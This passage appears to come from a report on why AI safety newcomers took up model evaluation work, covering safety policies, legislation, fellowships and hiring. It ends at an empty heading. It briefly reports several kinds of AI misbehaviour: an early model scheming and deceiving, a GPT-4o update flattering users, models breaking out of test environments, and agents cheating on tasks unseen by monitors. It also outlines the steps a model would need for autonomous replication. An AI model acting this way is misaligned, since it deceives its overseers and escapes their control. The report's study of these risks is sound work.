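The weights *a* and *b* measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each ability. A maths test written in confusing prose might have large weights on both reading and maths. As with BBQ, comparing models' results on several benchmarks can reveal the problem.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that authors state in advance what a score will mean, which population it covers, how they will run the test and what decision it should inform.

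Many ML researchers also lacked these skills. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that 27% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues relied at least partly on convenience sampling, using whatever examples are easiest to get. Those benchmarks came mostly from academic research, so an engineer without a research degree wasn't necessarily far behind the people already publishing. Bean and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist that newcomers can use while choosing tasks and scoring methods, when mistakes are easier to fix.

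People used to ordinary software testing also had to learn to think statistically. One failure of a unit test is usually enough to reveal a bug, because the same input should always produce the same output. A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so evaluators have to estimate how often a behavior occurs and how uncertain that estimate is. They also need a baseline to interpret a score. A score of 30% on a multiple-choice test with four options is barely better than guessing, while 30% on a set of week-long programming tasks could be impressive.

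People from other professions sometimes had more relevant experience. Psychologists and other social scientists already worked with constructs. In its early advertisement for research engineers, METR suggested that designing coursework or job tests for people could be useful preparation. ARENA's summer participants came from fields including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and 12 of the 26 had or were working towards a PhD. Many of them probably knew more about experiments than a typical software engineer, but less about production code.

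Threat modelling requires knowledge of how harm would happen in practice. METR, for example, tests for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and obtains more computing power. To write tasks for this, an evaluator has to work out the steps the model would need to take, which might include getting money, renting machines from a company that checks its customers' identities, running on unusual hardware and coordinating many copies of itself securely. METR's early advertisement listed fraud, identity checks, cybersecurity and distributed systems as bonus skills. Some engineers knew a lot about one of these subjects, but few would have known them all.

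Biology was further from most engineers' experience. An engineer can build a system that asks a model about laboratory procedures, but probably can't tell whether a fluent answer would work in practice. A biologist could, so a team with one of each might do better than either person alone. The UK's AI Security Institute told applicants for a 2026 engineering post that they didn't need to be researchers, but counted familiarity with computational biology tools as an advantage.

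Newcomers could learn some of these skills by reproducing an existing evaluation and then changing one part of it. BlueDot suggests setting aside 20 to 40 hours for such a project, including at least a full day for writing it up. It advises against worrying too much about originality on a first attempt, because good research taste takes months to develop. Some employers wanted applicants who already had practical experience. METR's *Task Development Engineer*, a job advertisement from August 2026, asked for several years of software engineering and experience building difficult evaluations. *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for UK AISI's alignment red team, was open to junior applicants only if they had completed a substantial research project on leading language models.

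## Why did a link to policy attract people to evaluations?

The link to policy gave newcomers a short explanation of how a small measurement could make AI safer. A test shows that a model can do something dangerous, the result crosses a threshold in a company policy or a law, and the developer has to take a precaution. This has happened, but less reliably than the explanation suggested, and most of the influence went to organisations that could test models before release.

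### From a test result to a precaution

Chris Painter ran METR's policy team, whose job was to decide what tests of dangerous capabilities should be used for. The team's answer was the frontier safety policy, in which a developer says in advance which abilities it is not ready to handle and what it will do when a model has one. METR developed the idea in early 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, with advice from Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how these policies work.

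A policy on biological weapons might set its threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through making one. Evaluators write tasks that stand in for this ability and try them on each new model. If a model succeeds, the developer must make it refuse such requests and protect its weights, because a thief could train the refusals away. A developer that can't yet do both stops work on more capable models until it can. Painter thinks a model that could automate AI research might need much stronger security, enough to keep out a foreign government, which may not be technically possible.

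Painter likes conditional policies because people who disagree about AI can still accept them. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away would expect to lose nothing by agreeing, since no model would meet the conditions before then. A newcomer could likewise start writing tests without first deciding how soon to expect dangerous models.

He also reports that the policies affect companies before a model crosses any threshold. Executives who had seen safety and security teams as good publicity realise that missing safeguards could one day delay a product, so they hire more people. He advises many of these companies, so this is a first-hand impression, but METR helped invent the policies and has an interest in their success.

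### How employers and advisers presented it

ARC Evals used the link to policy to recruit. In a 2023 advertisement for a software engineer, it said that, thanks to its work, people now took it for granted that developers should test for autonomous replication. Companies had promised the White House to do so. Anthropic had credited ARC Evals for its new safety policy, OpenAI had promised a similar one, and both the British government and Barack Obama had mentioned the team. ARC Evals explained that under such a safety policy, a company that reaches capability threshold X won't train a larger model until it reaches safety threshold Y.

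The job advertisement listed wanting a "pretty clear and direct story" about how one's work bears on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, as one reason the job might suit someone. It also expressed some uncertainty about whether the team was on the right track and said to expect changes of direction.

Apollo Research opened its beginner's guide by arguing, similarly, that evaluations underpin companies' safety policies and so already influence important decisions about releasing models. The guide called evaluations "highly impactful" for that reason, though it also warned that testing alone doesn't make a model safer.

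Advisers who wanted more technical people in policy pointed to gaps in existing proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, directed agencies to create guidance and benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, but did not specify what the benchmarks should contain. A good programmer could help work that out without political contacts or unusual social skills. Evaluations were probably the best-known way for such a person to contribute. Other options, such as designing chips that report how their owners use them, got less attention.

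Employers and advisers evidently expected this argument to appeal to newcomers. Their expectation is weaker evidence than a survey of newcomers' reasons, but ARC Evals was competing for engineers with companies that could pay more, and it put its political influence near the top of the page.

### The events that made it credible

| Date | Event | What it meant for testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | They promise tests before release, including for self-replication |
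| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety policy | It ties safeguards to capability thresholds |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | Britain and the United States announce government testing institutes |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign commitments at the Seoul summit | They promise to publish thresholds and precautions |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models will have to evaluate them |
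| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | It explains how developers can meet that duty |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and keep to them |

The speed of the first few events probably mattered, because someone choosing a research area at the end of 2023 had seen a small non-profit's idea reach company policy and an international summit within months. The institutes also created evaluation jobs in government, and Christiano joined the American one in 2024. In the comments on Rocket and colleagues' winter retrospective, the commenter who worked in AI policy took his move as a sign that the AI safety community was moving towards policy. Ryan Kidd thought it might instead mean that Christiano now favoured controlling AI systems over aligning them.

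The EU's code comes closest to putting the whole mechanism into law. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they are meeting binding duties. For their most capable models, signatories agree to define levels of risk, test against them and normally bring in independent evaluators.

California relies more on companies' own promises. SB 53 legally requires developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law lacks verification and quotes Governor Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The law's effect may still depend on how the state applies it, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices will influence AI policy elsewhere.

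Government support also fluctuated. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. By September 2026, however, the Trump administration had its own agreement with six AI companies, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the two sides set deadlines, although the accord isn't binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

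### Proposals in the US Congress

For more than a year, members of Congress had been trying to make testing a legal requirement. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to start standardised tests for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". The tests would have applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

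The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that it went from a discussion draft to a bill with sponsors from both parties in only seven weeks. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists its main duties. Developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and independent, government-licensed organisations would check the largest developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, explains that these organisations would judge whether a developer's safety framework, if followed, would reduce catastrophic risk enough. This work would require people who can assess safety plans as well as people who can write tests.

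LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the original bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised it, and two rival proposals have appeared. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | No formal Republican co-lead |
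| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a developer would need before release | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

None of the three is law. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given how fast models improve.

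A compulsory test can have little effect if the tester has no power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The framework's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish its tests on time.

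Evaluations also influenced the SAFE AI Act by accident, because tests that went wrong gave politicians an argument regardless of what the models scored. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the bill by pointing out that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Anthropic had disclosed four such break-ins that summer, which happened after a misconfiguration connected its cybersecurity tests to the internet.

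### Can a test show that a model has crossed a threshold?

Companies that write safety policies often ask METR which evaluations to use for each threshold, according to Painter. In these policies, the companies had promised to respond to certain abilities before anyone had settled how to measure them. This gave newcomers who wanted to build tests a good opening, but it also meant that a score might not trigger a response. For example, a developer can accept a high score on a virology test and still deny that the model has crossed the threshold. Companies also ask whether a model adds any danger beyond what a person could already cause with a search engine.

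It is getting harder to show that a model is still below a threshold. In early 2025 developers mostly argued that their models were safe because they did not yet have the dangerous capability. Anthropic's risk report still relied heavily on this argument when METR reviewed it in October 2026. To make the argument, developers need tasks that models fail. METR spent months building RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take specialists from leading companies about eight hours. Models already performed roughly as well as the specialists did in their first two hours. Painter expected models to master even tests this long soon. He suggested that policies might need other triggers, such as how people use a model or reports of incidents.

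Painter also worried that companies would publish long reports on dangerous capabilities and nobody qualified would read them. His example was his METR colleague Luca Righetti's review of OpenAI's biology tests. A company can easily make a few exploratory experiments sound like proof of a limit on a model's abilities. To establish a limit, testers have to keep making the tasks harder until the model fails, and then explain why those failures rule out the danger.

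### Cases in which a result led to a precaution

Claude Opus 4 is one of the clearest examples of evaluations affecting how a company released a model. Before Anthropic released it in May 2025, the company asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with stricter filters on questions about weapons and better protection for the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause serious harm.

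In both cases the developer acted on a result it could not interpret with confidence, which is more cautious than the simple explanation requires. The evaluations led to safeguards, but both models still went on sale.

Apollo Research came closer to stopping a release. It tested an early version of Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Anthropic had already noticed similar behaviour in its own tests, so Apollo's advice may have made little difference to the decision.

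Testing for autonomous replication shows how a test can change a rule even when a model fails it. ARC Evals tested an early version of GPT-4 on the steps needed to replicate on its own and found that it could not do so. A few months later, developers still promised the White House that they would test for self-replication. ARC Evals probably contributed more by defining a plausible danger than by reporting a score.

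### Cases in which the rule changed or the warning had no effect

Replication later lost much of its importance. Painter came to think that automated AI research was the more important turning point, because after it a developer could no longer predict what its models would be able to do next. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold in its policy with one for AI research. The change looks reasonable, but for someone who had spent a year on replication tests, it meant that a high score no longer had the same consequence.

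Other changes are harder to defend on those grounds. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could trigger its safeguards and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked the matching safeguards. It argued that a pause by one company would not help while others carried on.

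The original design had an exception for this situation. According to Painter, a developer could continue if it believed that AI was already intolerably dangerous and that stopping would make things worse, but it had to warn the government and the public and call for the state to intervene. Painter wanted companies to define these duties more clearly, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how close competitors were. Without these duties, the exception would let a company cross its own threshold whenever it expected a rival to do the same.

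Companies have also released models despite a warning, or before outsiders could see the results. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's scores and user trials looked good, so it released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI's release checks had not included a test for flattery, and it promised to add one. That spring, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report. A group of British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

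GPT-4o may be the more encouraging of these two cases for someone thinking of building evaluations, because a suitable test might have given the testers' unease enough weight to delay the update. But the case arose inside the company, where a newcomer with a public benchmark had no say.

### How much influence reached junior authors

The organisations in these cases had access to models before release, which independent newcomers lacked. ARC Evals told applicants that its connections to companies, governments and universities would let others quickly use any good work it did. A junior employee could share in that influence, though usually as one member of a team. An unknown author who ran the same experiment on a model already on sale was too late to affect its release and had nobody obvious to send the results to.

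Public benchmarks were one way around this. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, came largely from Stanford students working with senior academics. The American institute used it in testing OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in December 2024, and found that o1 solved 45% of the exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in its comparison. Students had therefore supplied part of a government test, but few student benchmarks are used in government tests, and there is no sign that this score affected o1's release.

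Fellowships offered another route. In the discussion of the winter 2023-24 programme, Kidd listed several MATS mentors whose work had contributed indirectly to policy. They included Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals and worked on capability evaluations, and Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Rocket and colleagues add that fellows had occasionally given such demonstrations to policymakers, which is a modest claim given that the programme had good reason to advertise any success.

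The link to policy also depended on what a newcomer chose to measure. Company policies mostly set thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research, so work on another subject might produce a useful result to which no threshold applied. For example, MORU is a benchmark of compassion towards animals and other non-human beings. A developer might train a model differently because of its MORU scores, but would not be obliged to act on them.

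Painter wanted outside researchers to check whether the tests companies publish support the conclusions they draw. Newcomers can do this useful work from the documents, without special access. But it takes more knowledge than running a benchmark, and carefully critiquing someone else's biology tests is probably less appealing as a first project than creating a new test with its own name.

### "Passing the buck"

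Some people heard the case for evaluations and wanted to do something else. Kidd said that people who saw evaluations as "passing the buck" wanted "heroic responsibility", the attitude that a person should take on the whole outcome, not just their assigned part. Someone with that attitude may find it unsatisfying to discover that a model is dangerous and then hand the result to the company that made it.

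This objection is partly right. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a threshold can at best delay the model, and the cases above suggest that developers don't like long delays. But alignment researchers also depend on other people. A new training method helps only if a developer adopts it, and the developer needs a way to tell whether it worked. Kidd himself called evaluations and policy work essential. He hoped that MATS's discussions of strategy might change the attitude he described, if it was common.

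The commenter who worked in AI policy thought that most MATS fellows could do more good at METR or a government institute than at a large AI company, since the companies already attracted talent easily. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, disagreed. He argued that whoever builds the most advanced AI needs an excellent alignment team, and that early-career researchers would learn more engineering at the large companies. He considered METR and the institutes solid choices for evaluations but said they did little else.

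This helps explain why fellows who liked the idea of an evaluation job still preferred to continue their own research. For most of them, a job at METR would have meant changing subject right after months of work on something else. Even a fellow who accepted the whole argument about thresholds could decide that someone else should write the tests.

### Pay and status

In early 2024, Kidd thought that jobs in AI governance probably offered worse pay, benefits and working culture than equally useful jobs at the big AI companies. He made an exception for evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which he said paid "pretty good wages", had high status and offered a culture comparable to the companies'. He thought government institutes probably paid less but carried considerable prestige. If he was right, evaluations let technical people do policy-relevant work without giving up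 as much as they would have in other policy jobs. His comment was an informed impression, without salary figures to support it.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main attraction for people entering the field through MATS. When the programme asked its alumni what stipend they would have needed, the average was $13.50 an hour, about a third of the $40 it had paid in summer 2023, and 35% would have participated unpaid. Rocket and colleagues point out that these answers are biased, because anyone who could not afford to take part never became an alumnus. Some of those who would have accepted less had savings or a job to go back to.

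Mentors also rated how much of fellows' motivation came from wanting to reduce the risks of AI. The median in winter 2023-24 was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. One commenter was not reassured, because many of the mentors had chosen to work at or closely with the big companies. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at one of those companies, compared with 27% of the rest. The low-scoring group had only about eight people, though, if the ratings covered the same 56 fellows as the mentors' other assessments.

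## Was an evaluation job as easy to get as an evaluation project was to start?

An evaluation job was harder to get than an evaluation project was to start. By 2026 anyone with an idea and an API account could start a project in an afternoon, but MATS and ARENA each accepted only about one applicant in twenty, and employers mostly wanted people who needed little supervision. Experience with evaluations helped some candidates, but coding agents were beginning to do much of the work that had made evaluations a good starting point for junior engineers.

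### Getting into a programme

MATS became much harder to get into. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from the programme, gives an acceptance rate of 33% for summer 2022, the first round with open applications. The rate was about 15% in both 2023 rounds. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of people who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

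*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's application data, counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers, so roughly 5% of applicants got one.

| Programme | Applicants | Places or offers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% |
| MATS, winter 2023-24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
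| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 completed applications | 98 | 7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 completed applications | About 120 offers | 5% |
| ARENA, early 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 8% |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 571 | 27 | 5% |

The last two MATS rows may not be comparable. In 2026 MATS moved to a central review with three stages, and the 2,210 people counted that year seem to be everyone who finished the first stage. If so, the 5% for 2026 should be compared with 4.3% for 2025, and admission did not get harder in 2026. About 11% of the 1,059 people who reached the last stage got an offer.

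ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Eight of the 26 people who finished its summer 2026 course had come from AI safety work or another fellowship, and only one was working as a software engineer when the course began. Earlier courses had included more mid-career engineers, who were considered a natural fit for evaluation work.

Other programmes were just as selective. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of hiring in the field, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%, although some have room for more people than they accept.

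The odds of getting at least one offer are better than these rates for someone who applies widely. A person with a 5% chance at each of six programmes would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But programmes look for similar things, so a weak applicant's chance is lower and a strong applicant's is higher.

A place at MATS for winter 2027 comes with a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 for computing. The computing money would pay for two full runs of PaperBench, one of the most expensive agentic benchmarks.

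### What evaluation mentors looked for

MATS's evaluation streams were a little less selective than its interpretability streams in summer 2026, but their choices were harder to predict. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares those choices with applicants' scores for research, machine learning, software engineering, maths and soft skills. A high maths score greatly improved an applicant's chances in interpretability but made almost no difference in evaluations. A high machine learning score helped somewhat in evaluations, while applicants there with high soft-skills scores were less likely to be ranked than others with similar technical scores. The soft-skills result may not reflect what mentors wanted, because overlap between the scores can alone produce negative results like this.

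Given one applicant whom an evaluation stream had ranked and one it had not, a statistical model using all five scores would identify the ranked applicant about 67% of the time, compared with 84% for interpretability and 50% for guessing. Evaluation mentors were evidently looking for something the scores did not capture.

One applicant's account suggests that a small evaluation project could help a newcomer get into an evaluation stream. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, the applicant recalls that mentors were most interested in two projects: WMDP, a benchmark used in research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and tests of autonomy at METR. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering. This is one person's experience, and the applicant thought the main lesson was that mentors valued research close to their own.

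Being turned down is weak evidence of a person's ability. *MATS fellow selection* finds that, in three earlier cohorts, application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission but not later performance. The predictions were weak partly because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, who were already fairly similar. Repeat applicants also did better in the selection process than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early screening.

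### What happened after a programme

At the end of ARENA's summer 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, all offered before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them as a direct result of their five weeks at ARENA's London office. Eight more were applying for jobs, five planned to, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field. ARENA asked participants on the last day, too early to learn how many of the applications succeeded.

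MATS, whose figures cover a longer period, reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes an earlier figure of 80% for participants before 2025. Most people who got into MATS therefore seem to have stayed in the field. But MATS chose people who already had good prospects. According to the review, other fellowships probably do no better than 80%, and short or remote ones probably do worse.

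None of these figures separates evaluators from other researchers, so most of the evidence about evaluation careers comes from individual cases. Pivotal's 129 alumni include the founders of PRISM Evals and people who went on to UK AISI. An independent programmer had a less encouraging experience, described in a report to funders, *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*. The programmer planned two months of work on Inspect and related projects, stayed for seven, and got 56 changes accepted. Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with UK AISI, based one of its packages on part of this work, but the programmer was still looking for long-term funding afterwards.

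Inspect Evals could not offer many jobs either. Arcadia Impact maintains the collection under contract to UK AISI. Jay, its head of technology and standards, had reviewed Declan McKenna's code for the compassion benchmark MORU. In a comment on McKenna's account of the project, Jay said that the Inspect Evals developers were remote contractors and that a restructure had left future hiring uncertain.

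### Why employers wanted "iterators"

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the talent the field needed. MATS described three types of researcher. A "connector" develops new ideas that link theory with experiments. An "iterator" runs experiments quickly, usually on somebody else's research agenda, and uses each result to choose the next one. An "amplifier" can do research but is most useful as a manager or communicator.

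Iterators were in the greatest demand. Safety teams at the large developers had long lists of experiments to run. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector's idea, so they needed people to test that idea more than they needed another connector. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals that built on promising existing work. The exception was organisations with 10 to 30 staff, which wanted amplifiers even more than iterators because they needed people to manage their existing researchers.

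Evaluation work was good practice for an iterator, because results came quickly and the research question could be taken from a mentor or a published paper. Someone who worked on the 2024 study guessed that MATS fellows who worked on evaluations, demonstrations, scalable oversight or control could become strong research engineers.

Employers who wanted iterators did not necessarily want beginners, though. The large developers asked for experienced iterators with a strong background in machine learning, and set a very high standard for programming because new staff had to work in enormous codebases. Small organisations would accept less experience, but still wanted some. MATS thought that someone hired from outside AI safety might need six months or more of training. Its examples of iterators included Neel Nanda, who was by then mentoring a large group of fellows. A three-week evaluation project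 could show that a person might become an iterator, but employers who wanted an experienced one would still hire someone else.

### Too few people to supervise

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a limited number of people well, so an organisation may have the money to hire and still be unable to take anyone on. Some larger organisations had people available to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

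Employers responded by choosing people who could work independently from the start. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Teichman reports that they learned much more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

That makes the public results of a solo evaluation project less useful for getting a job than newcomers might have hoped. MATS fellows had named their publication record as the main obstacle to a career. On Teichman's account, a person who published a benchmark alone had nobody to vouch for them, while someone who did a less impressive project with a known researcher might have been better placed. His finding also makes fellowships look essential, which is in MATS's interest, and he describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.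 But it fits MATS's application data, in which a reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind.

Even a fellowship did not always give employers enough evidence. Some found three months too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

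The number of fellows makes the shortage worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. A year earlier, Stephen McAleese estimated that the whole technical field had about 600 full-time staff. His figure was probably too low, and some fellows attend more than one programme or already have jobs, but employers would still have had far more junior candidates than they could hire.

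Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing one, which is why MATS could accept only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in winter 2026 even though supervisors were scarce. Mentoring might take an hour or two of technical discussion a week for three months, while MATS pays the fellow and provides research managers to help. In summer 2026, MATS had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, compared with 23 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023-24. It had found many more senior people willing to help for a few months, but their employers still had to decide whether they could manage another member of staff.

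Evaluators did have one advantage when applying to the large developers. According to Teichman, jobs putting safety measures into products usually went to existing employees, because outsiders had no way to learn the company's systems. But outsiders could be considered for safety research jobs if they were strongly committed to the mission or had particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models. This makes sense, since people can practise evaluations on public models without access to a company's code. However, Teichman says only that employers might consider such candidates, and gives no figure for how many they hired.

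### What job listings show

Few job listings targeted people starting their careers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 11 of the 69 AI safety roles it examined stated a minimum number of years of experience. The median minimum was four years, and hardly any of the 11 asked for two or less. Anthropic's job board, which the snapshot analysed separately because most of its jobs aren't about safety, had nearly the same small share of early-career posts.

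Eleven roles are too few to establish a typical requirement, and the other 58 may have been open to less experienced people. Still, the pattern matches METR's and Apollo Research's advertisements for evaluation jobs, in which the minimum experience for engineers ranged from five to eight years.

A larger analysis, *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, covers listings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. It focuses on the combinations of skills that different kinds of employer wanted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the same board called for information security skills. Some of those skills would also help with building hacking tests, so an evaluator with a security background could apply for a wider range of jobs.

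Both sources describe AI safety hiring as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to the market for evaluators. The number of listings is also weak evidence of how hard a job is to get, because a post with hundreds of applicants counts the same as one with none.

### How Inspect Evals changed its rules

Inspect Evals gave people without a mentor some of the supervision that was scarce elsewhere. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes the project's five-week volunteer programme. After a week of introduction, each volunteer wrote a plan for adding a benchmark, which a technical programme manager and another volunteer reviewed. The draft code went through the same kind of review, and the volunteer then submitted a final version with a report of the results. People outside the programme could also pick a benchmark from a public list and get help with it.

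The maintainers didn't have enough time for all this reviewing. *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding proposal, warned that the project was on track to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed at a bare minimum, even if submissions didn't grow. It predicted that unreviewed code and unfixed bugs would pile up.

On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the collection had become too large to maintain as a single package, having grown from a few examples in May 2024 to more than 120 evaluations. Different evaluations needed conflicting versions of the same software, and checking every submission thoroughly caused too much delay.

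The explanation doesn't include a flood of AI-written code, although other projects were struggling with one. In February 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, described in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* how AI had made code easy to submit while reviewing it still took people's time. Some projects had started accepting contributions by invitation only. GitHub warned that such restrictions could hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith the most.

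The new system makes it easier to get an evaluation listed. Inspect Evals first automatically checks, for example, that the repository is public and the evaluation's name isn't taken. Claude then checks whether the code appears able to run, matches its description and is free of obvious security problems. The old quality standards are now only recommendations.

But a listing helps a newcomer less than an accepted contribution used to, because it no longer means that an experienced maintainer has examined the work in detail. McKenna got that kind of review in early 2026, less than three months before the rule changed. Newcomers can still get feedback by fixing bugs in existing evaluations, although a bug fix is a smaller achievement to put on an application than a whole benchmark. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* welcomes such fixes and promises a review within a couple of days.

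### Agents that write and run evaluations

Coding agents can now attempt much of a junior evaluator's work. *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for AI agents working on Inspect Evals, covers preparing, checking and reviewing evaluations. Jay reported spending most of that quarter on agents. UK AISI provides an Inspect plugin that teaches coding agents to monitor running tests, read the logs and analyse the results. The programmer Simon Willison has released smevals, a tool for small evaluations, with instructions to tell a coding agent to read the documentation and then build the tests.

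These tools show that evaluators are handing such work to agents, but they don't show how good the resulting evaluations are. The maintainers of Inspect Evals encourage contributors to use agents but think agents work best when paired with a person, and they require a person to review and test all the code before submission. People are also still needed to read transcripts, since the AI monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed at least a third of the cheating on long software tasks.

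Agents are best suited to building the scaffold, running the models and organising the results, which are also the steps where engineers from industry had the clearest advantage. Deciding what to measure and how to interpret a score is harder to delegate to an agent.

Teichman's interviewees expected a similar shift across AI safety. They thought demand for junior people to carry out technical work would fall within two to five years, while judgement about which research is worth doing, and the ability to direct AI systems, would become more important. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. These teams also found that senior engineers got more out of coding agents, because they noticed when an agent's code was poorly designed. Junior engineers tended to accept the code and build on it until someone had to rewrite it.

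In a later comment, Teichman said that the large developers still wanted iterators but expected AI to replace most of those skills within a few years. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. This is bad news for newcomers who hoped to learn by running other people's experiments, since the judgement employers want usually comes from running many of them.

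Forecasts like these have a short record. Teichman told a reader who asked about the 2024 predictions that MATS had not formally checked how well they had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful but demand for each was changing, and he suggested looking again in two years. Cheaper evaluations could lead organisations to run many more of them, which would create work for people who can check what the agents produce. Junior evaluators could do some of that checking if they had learned to recognise a bad test.

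## Did the appeal of evaluations reflect their impact or their ease of entry?

The appeal of evaluations probably reflected both their impact and their ease of entry. Newcomers who explained their choice in public mostly talked about impact, but they were choosing among kinds of work they could already do, and evaluations were unusually easy to do. The two reasons are also hard to separate, because people are more likely to contribute to an area they can enter.

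### What each explanation predicts

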